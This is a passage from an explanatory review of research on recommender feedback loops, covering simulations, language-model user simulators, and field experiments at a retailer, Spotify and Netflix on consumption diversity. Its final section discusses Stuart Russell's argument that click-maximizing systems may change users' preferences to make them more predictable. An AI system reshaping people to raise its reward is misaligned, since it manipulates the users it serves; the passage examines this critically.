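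Another way to check is to ask people directly. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) used judgments from 51 MovieLens users about how much they wanted to see a large set of films that several algorithms had suggested. They tested 97 model configurations on both ordinary ratings and these judgments. The highest agreement between the two tests on which models surfaced films that users were very interested in was a τ of 0.29 for lists of ten films and 0.43 for lists of 100. No single way of setting up the ordinary test worked best throughout.

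Algorithmic confounding only partly explains these low figures, because ordinary ratings are also sparse and wanting to see a film differs from rating it highly afterwards. Whatever the cause, ordinary tests can rank good models low. The two models that did best on the direct judgments came 40th and 38th even in the ordinary test that agreed most closely with those judgments.

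## Later simulations with real histories and language-model users

Chaney and colleagues invented their users, their items and the rule users followed to choose items. Later simulations start from records of what real people bought, played or visited, and some use a language model to simulate users' choices. All of them still require an assumption about how people respond to recommendations, and some of their main results depend on that assumption.

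### Two years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues ran their simulation on Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm listening by 366. An adoption rate sets how often the simulated people choose from the system's list. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated two years with monthly retraining. Each simulated person was active on the same days as the real one and took the same number of items. The Last.fm items are 9,254 artists. The Amazon items are 1,448 product categories, such as coffee, so two people who buy different brands of coffee count as buying the same thing.

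On Amazon, concentration generally rose as users followed recommendations more often. With SpectralCF, a method that analyses the network of users and items, the Gini coefficient of the item totals was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. The average Jaccard index between users more than doubled with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2, a neural network that also uses details such as age and product type. On Last.fm, the index rose by at most about 15%, and it fell slightly with ItemKNN, a neighbourhood method that recommends items similar to those a person already consumes.

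On Amazon, the three methods that made shoppers most alike already recommended very few of the items in the accuracy test that Barlacchi and colleagues ran before the loop began. SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7% of the items (about 25), DCN-V2's covered 4.1% and BPR's covered 7.5%, while the other five methods covered 39% or more. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 had the lowest initial coverage and produced the largest rise in similarity. Because the study had no version trained only once, it is unclear how much retraining added to these rises.

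The ranking of methods also depends on the set-up. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the simulation with 2,191 Amazon shoppers. SpectralCF made the shoppers only moderately more alike. LightGCN, a graph method absent from the later paper, had the strongest effect, raising similarity by up to 110%. NeuMF, a neural form of matrix factorization, lowered it by up to 33%.

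### What happens when nobody follows the recommendations

After the two simulated years, people with higher adoption rates had generally spread their consumption more evenly over the items they used. The effect was mild on Amazon and strong on Last.fm, where the individual Gini coefficient fell sharply as adoption rose, for every recommender. But within each simulation, that coefficient rose month by month at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume.

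Barlacchi and colleagues included an adoption rate of zero, at which the system retrains but nobody chooses from its lists. They don't discuss this case separately, but they report that the coefficient rises at all adoption rates. If it rises even when nobody follows recommendations, the rise alone is not evidence that recommendations narrow consumption.

One possible cause is the rule for choices that simulated users make without the recommender. The pool for these choices is 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unknowns. Apart from random noise and a bonus for rare items, the chance of picking an item is proportional to (1 + s)^(G/τ), where s is the item's total popularity, G is the user's own Gini coefficient and τ measures how exploratory the user is. With τ = 1 and G = 0.5, a category with 100 times the purchases of another is about 10 times as likely to be chosen.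 With G = 0.7, it is about 25 times as likely. A user whose consumption becomes less even therefore favours popular items more, which can make consumption less even still, creating a feedback loop that doesn't involve the recommender.

The rise can also come from the measure itself, because the Gini coefficient can grow as purchases accumulate. Someone who buys coffee every other time and something new in between has a Gini coefficient of 0 after two purchases, 0.41 after 20 and 0.49 after 200, although their habits never change. Similarity, which also rose over time on Amazon at every adoption rate, has the same weakness. If two people each pick items at random from a catalogue, their Jaccard index is about 0.05 when each has picked a tenth of it and about 0.11 when each has picked a fifth.

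At full adoption, the rule for independent choice plays no part, so the rise there must come from the recommender, the measure or both, which the simulation cannot separate. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date gives better evidence, because the histories are equally long. In that comparison, recommendations made each person's consumption more even than the rule for independent choice would have.

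Consumption can become more even without becoming broader. On Last.fm, SpectralCF brought artists almost no new listeners. Its users mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew.

### Recommending places in a city

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, simulated visits to restaurants, shops and other places in New York, using records from 1,083 users of the check-in service Foursquare. The recommender retrained weekly for about three months. Simulated users who ignored its suggestions either explored somewhere new or returned to a place they knew, and were more likely to return to places they visited often. Their chance of exploring was 0.6 × S^−0.21, where S is the number of places already visited. This gives 37% after 10 places and 23% after 100.

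With full adoption of MultiVAE, a neural network, the average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, while the coefficient for visits across all venues rose by about 47%, to 0.7. Each person spread their visits more evenly, but many people went to the same places. ItemKNN slightly reduced both coefficients. The results for Tokyo were similar, and retraining MultiVAE daily instead of weekly made little difference.

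Mauro and colleagues also found that under MultiVAE, the most popular tenth of venues received 57% of first-time visits, compared with 33% of all the pairings of people and venues in the original records. This comparison probably mixes the recommender's effect with a difference between first-time and habitual visits that may exist even without a recommender. First-time visits at zero adoption would be a fairer baseline. The gain in individual diversity also depends on the baseline, because under the rule for independent choice, people return to their usual places most of the time.

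*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates meals out in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. Residents who ignore a recommendation go where they really went, according to their phone data, so the simulation doesn't use an invented rule for independent choice. It also limits how far people travel and how many customers a venue can take. In the main runs, however, all residents follow the recommendations on every food trip.

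The study includes a control that Barlacchi and colleagues lacked, a version of each recommender trained only once. After almost three years of weekly retraining, between 21% and 71% of the food venues had no visits from simulated residents, depending on the city and method. When the recommenders were trained only once, the range was 5% to 30%. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of this loss in every case.

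The loss is so large partly because the system learns only from the last four months and stops recommending any venue without visits in that time. With full adoption, nobody finds the venue independently and brings it back into the data. A café that averages one random visit every four months has a 37% chance of getting none in a given four-month period, and a 98% chance of at least one such empty period in three years. If it averages five visits every four months, the three-year chance is only 6%. Real customers who walk past would keep some of these cafés in the data, so the simulation is close to a worst case.

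Weng and colleagues also measured income segregation on a scale from 0, for time split evenly among four income groups, to 1, for time spent with only one. In Boston, the real visits scored 0.29. A method that sends residents back to their own favourites raised this to 0.35, while one based on everybody's movements lowered it to 0.18 by crowding people into the same venues. This method and one based on similar users, which both draw on other people's histories, made residents' choices 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar as in the real data. The method based on favourites scored highest in the standard accuracy test, which rewards predicting that people will go back to familiar places.

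### Recommenders that generate item codes

A generative recommender represents each product as a short sequence of codes. It generates a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model generates words, instead of scoring each product separately.

A product's codes approximate its vector in steps. If the vector were the single number 37 and the first set of codes were 0, 20 and 40, the closest code would be 40, leaving a remainder of −3. If the second set were −4, 0 and 4, the closest to that remainder would be −4. The first code gives the product's general region, and later codes refine it. If users keep choosing printer paper, retraining can raise the probability of its first code, which favours every product that shares that code, including those nobody has chosen. The range of codes can therefore narrow even while individual recommendations keep changing.

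In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a simulation called RecLoop to compare two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The users were about 5,000 language-model agents shopping for office products and 20,000 shopping for toys. Each agent had a profile based on a real customer's reviews and a memory of its recent choices. In each of 15 cycles, every agent had to pick one of five products the system showed it, and the system then retrained on the results.

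| Recommender | Overlap of lists at the end, office products | Overlap of lists at the end, toys | Gini of exposure, toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

The overlap is the average Jaccard index between pairs of users' lists. Two lists of five products score 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two.

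Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow exposure less and homogenize users more slowly than conventional ones. The results for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed. For toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four systems, and both generative systems concentrated exposure more than the conventional ones at the start and at the end. For office products, all four systems ended with a Gini coefficient between 0.966 and 0.993. A coefficient of 0.993 would result from spreading all exposure evenly over 17 of the 2,420 products.

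In TIGER's office recommendations, the entropy of the codes fell by 53.6% for the first code, 40.4% for the second and 13.4% for the third. The ten most common first codes rose from 27.0% to 86.6% of recommendations. For OneRec, entropy fell less for the first two codes, by 18.4% and 18.9%, and by the same 13.4% for the third.

Some of the variety at the last level is guaranteed, because five products that share their first two codes must differ in the third if each has its own sequence. Yang and colleagues calculate the measure by looking up the codes of the recommended products, which they could also have done for SASRec's and Mamba4Rec's lists. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that this kind of narrowing is specific to generative systems.

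Tokenization, the process of making the codes, had inconsistent effects. Codes can reflect product descriptions or purchase patterns. For office products, TIGER ended up using far fewer distinct third-level codes when the codes came from purchases. Yang and colleagues suggest that purchase data place popular products close together, which builds popularity into the codes. But the source of the codes made little difference to OneRec on the same products, and for toys, the range of finer codes OneRec used narrowed less when they came from purchases.

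Larger models kept more of the codes in use. After 15 cycles of recommending toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters used 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 codes at each of the three levels, compared with 63, 119 and 70 for a version with 0.5 billion. The effect was weaker for office products. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps.

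### Errors that language models add to the loop

Language models can also work inside the recommender. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied three such uses: inventing interactions for items that have none, writing profiles of users and items, and making the recommendations. They ran each system through five rounds of retraining on data about films, books and local businesses. In the main runs, they did not simulate users' choices, and the system's recommendations became each user's new history.

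GPT-4o completed the film viewers' profiles by guessing personal details that the MovieLens data also record. It got the occupation wrong for 93% of users, the age for 74% and the gender for 25%. It labelled many users film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data. Film ratings are poor evidence of someone's job, so the high error rate for occupation is unsurprising. Even the gender guesses were little better than calling everyone male, which would be wrong for 28% of the full MovieLens population. These errors are a problem because the recommender then trains on the guesses as if they were facts. Retraining did not correct them, and the error rate for occupation stayed above 93%.

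The system that recommended items directly invented 4% of the films it recommended, 7% of the books and 13% of the local businesses. It used OPT-6.7B, a small language model from 2022, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The system did not favour popular items more than users' real choices did, but the systems that used invented interactions or written profiles did on all three datasets. Across the systems, the bias towards popular items generally grew over the five rounds.

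Park and colleagues also argue that the direct recommender came to rely on its own output. For 86% to 92% of users, the past item the model weighted most was one the system had recommended earlier. But those were also the newest items in each history, and the model may just favour recent items. When real choices made up half of the new items, the share fell to between 45% and 65%, which is roughly what one would expect if the model favours recent items regardless of their source.

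The accuracy results are clearer, and real choices evidently helped keep the recommendations close to what people wanted. When the direct recommender learned only from its own recommendations on the film data, the share of users' real choices it found fell by up to 6% over the five rounds. The share rose by 24% when half of the new data were real choices.

### Which results survive a different choice rule

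These simulations differ most in how a user chooses.

| Simulation | Choosing from the system's list | Choosing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Barlacchi and colleagues | In proportion to the system's scores | Popular items, favourites and some unknowns |
| Mauro and colleagues | In proportion to the system's scores | Return to a known place or explore |
| Weng and colleagues | In proportion to the system's scores | The person's real visit |
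| Yang and colleagues | A language model picks one of five | Never happens |
| Park and colleagues | The user takes everything | The person's real choices, in some runs |

In the first three simulations, the system's score decides what the user picks from the list, so the user agrees with the recommender by construction. These simulations can estimate how a system's lists would redistribute consumption, but they cannot measure whether people would like the results better or reject them.

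Rising concentration is the most robust finding. It appears with most recommenders in the simulations based on real histories, and RecLoop found it with all four of its systems under a very different choice rule. ItemKNN's effects were also relatively mild in three studies. It reduced concentration in New York, concentrated listening the least on Last.fm and left the fewest venues unvisited in all four American cities. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because Luca Pappalardo is an author of all three and they use the same rule for choosing from a list.

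Homogenization depends heavily on the recommender and the data, even when the choice rule stays the same. The findings on individual diversity are the least robust. In Barlacchi and Mauro's simulations, users left to themselves often repeated past choices, so following recommendations spread their consumption more evenly. Simulated users who tried new things more often could show the opposite effect.

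### Whether language-model agents behave like people

A language model can replace a fixed choice rule, but its choices are also only assumed to resemble people's until someone compares them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate RecLoop's agents against real interactions. Each agent must also pick one of five products, whereas real people often want none of them. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that language-model users accept most film suggestions whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. In a feedback loop, overly agreeable users would falsely confirm the system's recommendations each time it was retrained.

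Researchers have begun to compare simulated users directly with real ones. *AlignUSER* (2026) compares several kinds of agent with records of human shopping sessions. People viewed an average of 5.3 pages per session. Agents from an earlier simulator, Agent4Rec, viewed 4.0, and their purchase rate differed from the human rate by 12.1 percentage points. AlignUSER's own agents, trained to predict how a shopping site responds to their actions, viewed 5.1 pages, and their purchase rate came within 2.5 points of the human rate. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checks its agents against held-out ratings, actions and timestamps.

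These are real tests against human behaviour, but agents can match the average session and still choose the wrong products or respond wrongly to a changed list. Some of the other evidence is circular, because both papers also use GPT-4o to judge how human the agents seem, so one language model is assessing another. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) points out that many simulators ignore the visual layout of the page, and that those trained on real sessions often match single actions instead of whole sequences. An agent could predict most next clicks correctly and still behave less and less like the person it imitates over 15 rounds of retraining, because each mistake changes the list it sees next.

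A more relevant test would use an experiment in which a platform randomly assigned real users to different recommenders. Researchers would simulate the same change with agents based on those users, without showing the agents the outcome, and check whether the simulation predicted the measured difference in diversity. The Spotify podcast experiment would be suitable, but without recommender retraining, it could validate only the agents' first reactions.

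## Individual and aggregate diversity in theory and in field experiments

A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what the group consumes as a whole. If three people who each read a different genre all switch to the same two genres, individual diversity (genres per person) rises from 1 to 2, while aggregate diversity (genres that anyone reads) falls from 3 to 2. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox, although Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain for individuals is illusory.

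Individual diversity can also fall without aggregate diversity falling, when people who share the same range of items each settle on a different favourite. Field experiments have found versions of both this pattern and its opposite, partly because they did not all compare personalized recommendations with the same alternative.

### A market with two products

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, use a small model to explain how recommendations can concentrate sales. Customers with similar tastes arrive one at a time, and each buys either product W or product B. Without a recommendation, a customer would choose W with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more to this group so far, or tosses a coin if they are level. The customer accepts the recommendation with probability r and otherwise keeps to the original choice. W's chance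 of making the next sale is therefore

p(1 − r) + r when W leads, and p(1 − r) when B leads.

Eventually one product takes a permanent lead, and W's market share settles at one of these two values. W can stay ahead only if the first value is above one half, and B can stay ahead only if the second is below one half.

| p | r | W's share if it ends up ahead | W's share if it ends up behind | Chance that W ends up behind |
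|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 93% | Cannot happen | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 85% | 35% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 70% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 89% | 14% | 48% |

The chances in the last column come from treating W's lead as a random walk that moves up or down by one with each sale. With p = 0.70 and r = 0.50, W makes the next sale 60% of the time when sales are level. While W leads, it makes 85% of the sales, so once it is one sale ahead it has an 82% chance of never being caught. If B gets one sale ahead, its chance of never being caught is only 46%. Each time sales are level, W therefore has a 49% chance of taking a permanent lead and B has an 18% chance. Otherwise, sales become level again and the process repeats, so W ends up with the permanent lead in 73% of cases.

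In the last row of the table, customers are almost indifferent between the products and usually accept the recommendation. One product becomes a hit, but early luck largely decides which. In the third row, the less likely outcome is more even than the original 60–40 split, but it happens only 19% of the time, and the leading product's average share still rises to 67%. Fleder and Hosanagar find that average concentration rises for most combinations of p and r. The exceptions occur at extreme values and mostly result from the assumption that the system starts with one recorded sale of each product.

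The model leaves out personalization, since everyone in the group gets the same recommendation. It also gives every customer the same probabilities and keeps total sales fixed, so it cannot represent a change in the range of products one person buys or a recommendation that leads to an extra purchase.

### Broader baskets and bigger hits

Fleder and Hosanagar relax these assumptions in a simulation that places 50 customers and 50 products on a two-dimensional map of tastes. Customers prefer nearby products. At first, they know many of the mainstream products at the centre and a few close to their own position. In the main version, customers are about 1,000 times less likely to choose a known product that is twice as far away as another, and they can also buy nothing.

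In the simulation, a recommendation makes the customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily raises the chance of buying it. One recommender finds the customers with the most similar purchase records and suggests the product they have bought most. Another divides their purchases of each product by its total sales and suggests the product with the highest ratio. If similar customers account for 5 of one film's 50 sales and 2 of another's 4, the first recommender ranks the film with 50 sales higher, and the second reverses the order. Adjusting for popularity in this way may still not increase aggregate diversity.

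The simulation can produce the diversity paradox because a product that is new to one customer may already be popular with similar customers. Suppose ten people with similar tastes each buy one film a week. Six always buy film X, and the other four each buy a different niche favourite. If the system introduces those four to X and they start alternating between X and their favourite, each of them buys two different films instead of one, and they could accurately report that the recommender had helped them discover something. But X's share of sales rises from 60% to 80%, and each niche film's share falls from 10% to 5%.

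The effect also depends on what the recommender replaces. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that personalized recommendations can increase aggregate diversity if they replace a best-seller list, which favours popular products even more strongly.

### A retailer with and without recommendations

Early studies did not settle whether recommenders more often spread consumption across more items or concentrate it on fewer. Lee and Hosanagar (2017; journal version 2019) list eight of these studies in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* Four reported that recommenders spread consumption, two reported that they concentrated it, and two reported that the effect depended on the algorithm. Many relied on simulations, and Lee and Hosanagar note that the few with field data lacked a comparable group of people who saw no recommendations.

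Their own study makes that comparison in a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, covering 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. It compares shoppers who saw no recommendations with shoppers who saw recommendations from collaborative filtering, some based on what other people had viewed ("people who viewed this also viewed") and some on what other people had bought.

Collaborative filtering lowered aggregate diversity, as measured by the Gini coefficient, across a wide range of product categories. The effect was larger for recommendations based on purchases than for those based on views. One likely reason is that purchases are scarcer. If one view in 50 leads to a sale, a product with 100 views has only two purchases for the system to learn from.

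Holtz and colleagues summarize the retailer's result as a neutral-to-positive effect on individual diversity, which did not fall as aggregate diversity did. An analysis of which products people bought together helps explain the difference. Recommendations led shoppers to explore new kinds of products, but similar shoppers explored the same ones, much as the four film buyers all discovered X.

Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but popular products gained even more. If a popular product's sales rose from 100 to 200 and a niche product's from 10 to 15, the niche product would sell 50% more while its share of their combined sales fell from 9% to 7%. Rising concentration therefore doesn't always mean the makers of niche products are worse off.

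The retailer's experiment used random assignment and measured real purchases, so it is strong evidence that standard collaborative filtering can concentrate sales relative to having no recommendations. It is weaker evidence about current systems, which can learn more from products with little data than the retailer's simple filters could.

### Personalized podcasts against popular ones

On Spotify, personalization had nearly the opposite effect. In an experiment with first-time podcast listeners, Holtz and colleagues compared a personalized home-screen shelf of ten podcasts with one showing the most popular podcasts in each user's demographic group.

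Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. The share of users who streamed at least one podcast rose from about 4.8% to 6.5%, which accounts for the whole increase. Users who would have streamed a podcast with either shelf streamed slightly fewer podcasts with the personalized shelf.

Holtz and colleagues also estimated how personalization affected the diversity of listening among people who would have streamed with or without it, to avoid comparing two differently composed sets of listeners. They used age, gender and account age to estimate who these people were, and found that personalization lowered their average entropy by 11.29%. This is close to the raw difference of 11.51%, but the 11.29% estimate is causal only if those three characteristics capture the relevant differences between people.

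Aggregate diversity rose. The Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening was less concentrated. Listeners' mixes of categories also differed more from one another. This fits Fleder and Hosanagar's point about best-seller lists, because the comparison group's shelf was made up of best-seller lists for different demographic groups.

The fall in individual diversity is harder to interpret. Listeners streamed only about 1.6 podcasts each over the two weeks, and the researchers divided each stream equally among the podcast's category tags. One stream of a podcast with four tags therefore has an entropy of 1.39, while two streams of podcasts with one tag each, in different categories, have an entropy of 0.69. Personalized lists could lower entropy by favouring podcasts with fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues could not determine how much of the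 fall came from this effect. The shelf also disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast, so the test mostly measured how people started listening to podcasts.

The experiment offers some evidence on whether recommendations changed what people wanted. Among people who streamed podcasts from the home screen, the entropy of those streams was 17.70% lower with personalization. For streams from other parts of the app, such as search and the user's library, it was 3.31% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own. But someone who found a podcast on the home screen might return to it through the library, which would produce the same pattern without a broader change in taste.

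The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the test ended, which is also evidence against a lasting change. This evidence has a weakness too, because Spotify briefly removed the shelf and in late May gave everyone the personalized version. This would have made the two groups more alike even if the earlier recommendations had a lasting effect.

### Spotify users' own choices

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied music listening by more than 100 million subscribers. They compared listening that users directed themselves, for example through searches and their own playlists, with "programmed" listening, for example through personalized playlists and radio stations generated from a song.

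Their measure accounts for how similar the songs are. Each song has a vector, and songs that often appear in the same playlists have similar vectors. A person's score is the average cosine similarity between the songs they play and the centre of their listening, so a higher score means less diversity. Someone who splits their listening equally between two songs whose vectors are equal in length and at right angles scores 0.71. If the two songs are nearly identical, the score is close to 1. Entropy over songs would be 0.69 in both cases.

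For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less diverse than self-directed listening. People whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 also tended to shift away from programmed listening. Both results are correlations. People may use radio when they want more of the same and search when they want something different, and someone whose taste is broadening may search more as a result. The programmed category also includes playlists curated by editors, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

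Users' diversity relative to one another was fairly stable over time. A user's score in one month had a correlation of 0.72 with their score in the next, and 0.56 with their score a year later, after adjustment for how much they listened. These correlations would have been just as high if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount, so they cannot rule out a general narrowing.

Users who listened to more diverse music were also more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left within a year at a rate about 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above for those with the broadest. This gives platforms a reason to consider diversity, though enthusiasm for music could cause both broad listening and loyalty.

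Anderson and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on 540,000 users of the free service. For one week, they varied the order of songs in playlists devoted to particular decades. Ranking songs by similarity to a user's taste instead of by popularity raised streams by 25.66% among people with narrow listening and by 10.03% among people with broad listening. The experiment is evidence about who responds to similar songs, but it did not measure whether hearing them narrowed anyone's listening.

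### Sixty days of improvements at Netflix

Both the retailer and Spotify's podcast team compared personalization with something simpler. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a personalized system. The experiment covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the system as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements included new model designs and different weights for actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. None targeted titles by popularity.

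The Herfindahl index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. For plays, the index is the probability that two plays picked at random are of the same title. With millions of subscribers, those two plays almost always come from different people, so the fall is modest evidence that the improvements made viewers less alike. However, it doesn't measure how much any two viewers' full histories overlap.

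Most of the shift was from the most popular 5% of titles to the next 45%, with little change in the least popular half. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system recommends each user's best match if it can identify it, and a hit otherwise. Suppose the best match is a hit for 60% of users, a moderately popular title for 30% and a niche title for 10%. If the system identifies half of the moderately popular matches and a tenth of the niche ones, its recommendations are 84% hits, 15% moderately popular titles and 1% niche titles. If those rates rise to 60% and 12%, the mix becomes 80.8%, 18% and 1.2%.

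Niche titles gain little in this example because few users prefer them to all others, and most of those matches are still hard for the system to identify. The model assumes that better technology helps moderately popular titles more than niche ones, so it can explain the result but is not independent evidence for it. Aridor and colleagues expect the assumption to hold only for fairly mature systems, which already match people reliably to hits.

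The number of distinct titles per user rose by 1.2%, while total plays rose by 0.62% and viewing hours by 0.37%. Each episode of a series counts as a play, so people tried more titles rather than just watching more episodes of the same ones. The number of distinct titles is a limited measure of individual diversity, because someone who watches eleven crime dramas instead of ten has tried another title but no new genre.

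Users also watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter. However, these titles and positive ratings both fell slightly as a share of all titles started. Better recommendations may have persuaded people to try some extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices. The researchers could not tell whether the titles that replaced people's earlier choices were better or worse.

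The experiment doesn't measure the total effect of having recommendations, because both groups had personalized ones. It also tested many changes together, so it cannot show which of them spread out viewing. All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has an interest in evidence that its recommender broadens viewing. Random assignment and a large sample make the measured differences credible, but an independent team could not easily repeat the test.

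### How the baseline reverses the result

A second Netflix study helps reconcile these findings because it compares one system with several alternatives. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American users, who could choose from around 7,000 titles. In the model, each user watches one title or nothing each day. The chance of watching a title depends on the user's viewing history and on whether the title is recommended. The researchers then used the model to calculate how viewing would change if the recommendations were replaced.

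They report each alternative relative to the current system. Turning the comparison around gives the effect of the current system relative to each alternative.

| Current system compared with | Chance of watching something | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | +19% | +2.6% | +0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | +14% | −30% | +0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | +4% | −27% | −1.1% |

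By the Herfindahl index, the same recommender makes viewing slightly more concentrated than random titles do and much less concentrated than a popularity list does. The retailer and Spotify results also differ by baseline. Lee and Hosanagar found that sales became more concentrated than with no recommendations, while Holtz and colleagues found that listening became less concentrated than with a set of popular podcasts. These results are compatible because a personalized system can favour popular items more than people would on their own but less than a best-seller list does.

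The match is not exact, because random recommendations promote obscure titles and showing no recommendations does not. The retailer and Spotify also differ in their products and algorithms, which could explain some of the gap.

The last row of the table suggests that the type of personalization matters too. Matrix factorization is also personalized, but in the model it concentrates viewing far more than the current system does. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version, so the gap probably overstates how much the current system differs from the one Netflix used ten years earlier. The holdback experiment's smaller effects make sense next to these estimates. It raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the 4% loss that the model predicts from going back to matrix factorization.

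All the figures in the table are model estimates. They depend on the assumption that, once the model accounts for the information the system had about a user and a title, the remaining variation in who saw which recommendation is effectively random. The researchers tested the model with an experiment that promoted some categories of title and demoted others, with about 1 million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a 0.86 correlation with the actual results. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of small changes, but replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change.

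The model also separates the effect of recommendations from what people would have watched anyway. People watch a title more often when the system recommends it to them than the average user would without a recommendation. About 51% of this gap exists because the system chooses people who were already more likely to watch, and another 42% because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. The remaining 7% is the effect that the recommendation would have on an average user. A platform that attributed the whole gap to recommendations would therefore overestimate their effect by about a factor of two.

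### How the measure reverses it

In the same table, concentration is 30% lower under the current system than under a popularity list when measured by the Herfindahl index, but almost the same or very slightly higher when measured by the Gini coefficient.

The Herfindahl index can rise while the Gini coefficient stays the same. Suppose four films have 12 plays between them. If the plays are divided 6, 6, 0 and 0, both measures are 0.5. If they are divided 9, 1, 1 and 1, the Gini coefficient is still 0.5, but the Herfindahl index is 0.58. The bigger hit in the second division raises the Herfindahl index, but every film now has at least one play, which offsets the hit's effect on the Gini coefficient.

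In a catalogue of thousands of titles, the Herfindahl index mostly reflects the biggest hits, while the Gini coefficient also depends heavily on the many titles that few people watch. Lee and Hosanagar used the Gini coefficient and the Netflix holdback study used the Herfindahl index, so their results would not be directly comparable even if both had used the same baseline.

Whether diversity rises or falls can also depend on which users are counted. On Spotify, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalization among people who streamed a podcast, but 21.16% higher among all users. Someone who streams no podcasts has an entropy of 0, and personalization increased the number of people who streamed one by about 36%. Multiplying 1.36 by 0.885, to account for the lower average entropy among listeners, gives roughly the 21% rise. The figure for all users shows whether the population's podcast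 listening gained variety from a starting point of almost none. The figure for listeners is more relevant to whether personalization narrows what a person hears.

### What short experiments miss

The Spotify test lasted two weeks and the Netflix test 60 days, while many simulations of feedback loops cover years. A short test can measure how people respond to new recommendations, but concentration from repeated retraining may take longer to build up. This concentration could not occur in the Spotify test because the recommendations stayed fixed throughout.

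A longer test could still miss part of the loop if both groups' behaviour enters the same training data. Suppose a new recommender raises a song's plays by 20% among half of the users and has no direct effect on the other half. The song's plays in the combined data rise by 10%, and a model trained on that data may recommend the song more to both halves. This would increase the song's total audience but not necessarily the difference between the halves, which is what the experiment measures.

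To measure the feedback loop, a platform would have to train a separate model on each group's behaviour alone and let both models retrain for months. It would also need a third group whose model never retrained on responses to its own recommendations. None of these field experiments did this. They provide good evidence about the immediate effects of particular recommenders, but they neither confirm nor rule out the gradual homogenization seen in simulations.

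## Does optimizing for engagement make people more predictable?

A recommender's click predictions improve when it learns more about people, but also when people become easier to predict. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms make people more predictable. He wrote that the solution for a system that maximizes clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not simply to show people what they like. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length.

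The argument doesn't require the system to have intentions or to understand people. Training favours whatever brings in the most clicks, and changing people may bring in more than serving them as they are. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. People whose clicks are easier to predict give a platform more clicks.
2. Recommendations can change people in that direction.
3. Training rewards the system for doing so.
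4. Deployed systems have done it.

zdgroff accepts that this would happen in a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubts the fourth step. For the algorithms of 2021, any gain from changing people would probably have been lost in the noise, and would have been small next to the gain from showing people what they already liked.

### Measuring predictability

Suppose someone divides their clicks equally among politics, cooking, football and travel. The entropy of their clicks is 2 bits, and the best guess about the topic of their next click is right 25% of the time. If 85% of their clicks go to politics and 5% to each of the other topics, entropy falls to about 0.85 bits and the best guess is right 85% of the time. (Bits use logarithms to base 2, so 1 bit equals 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale.)

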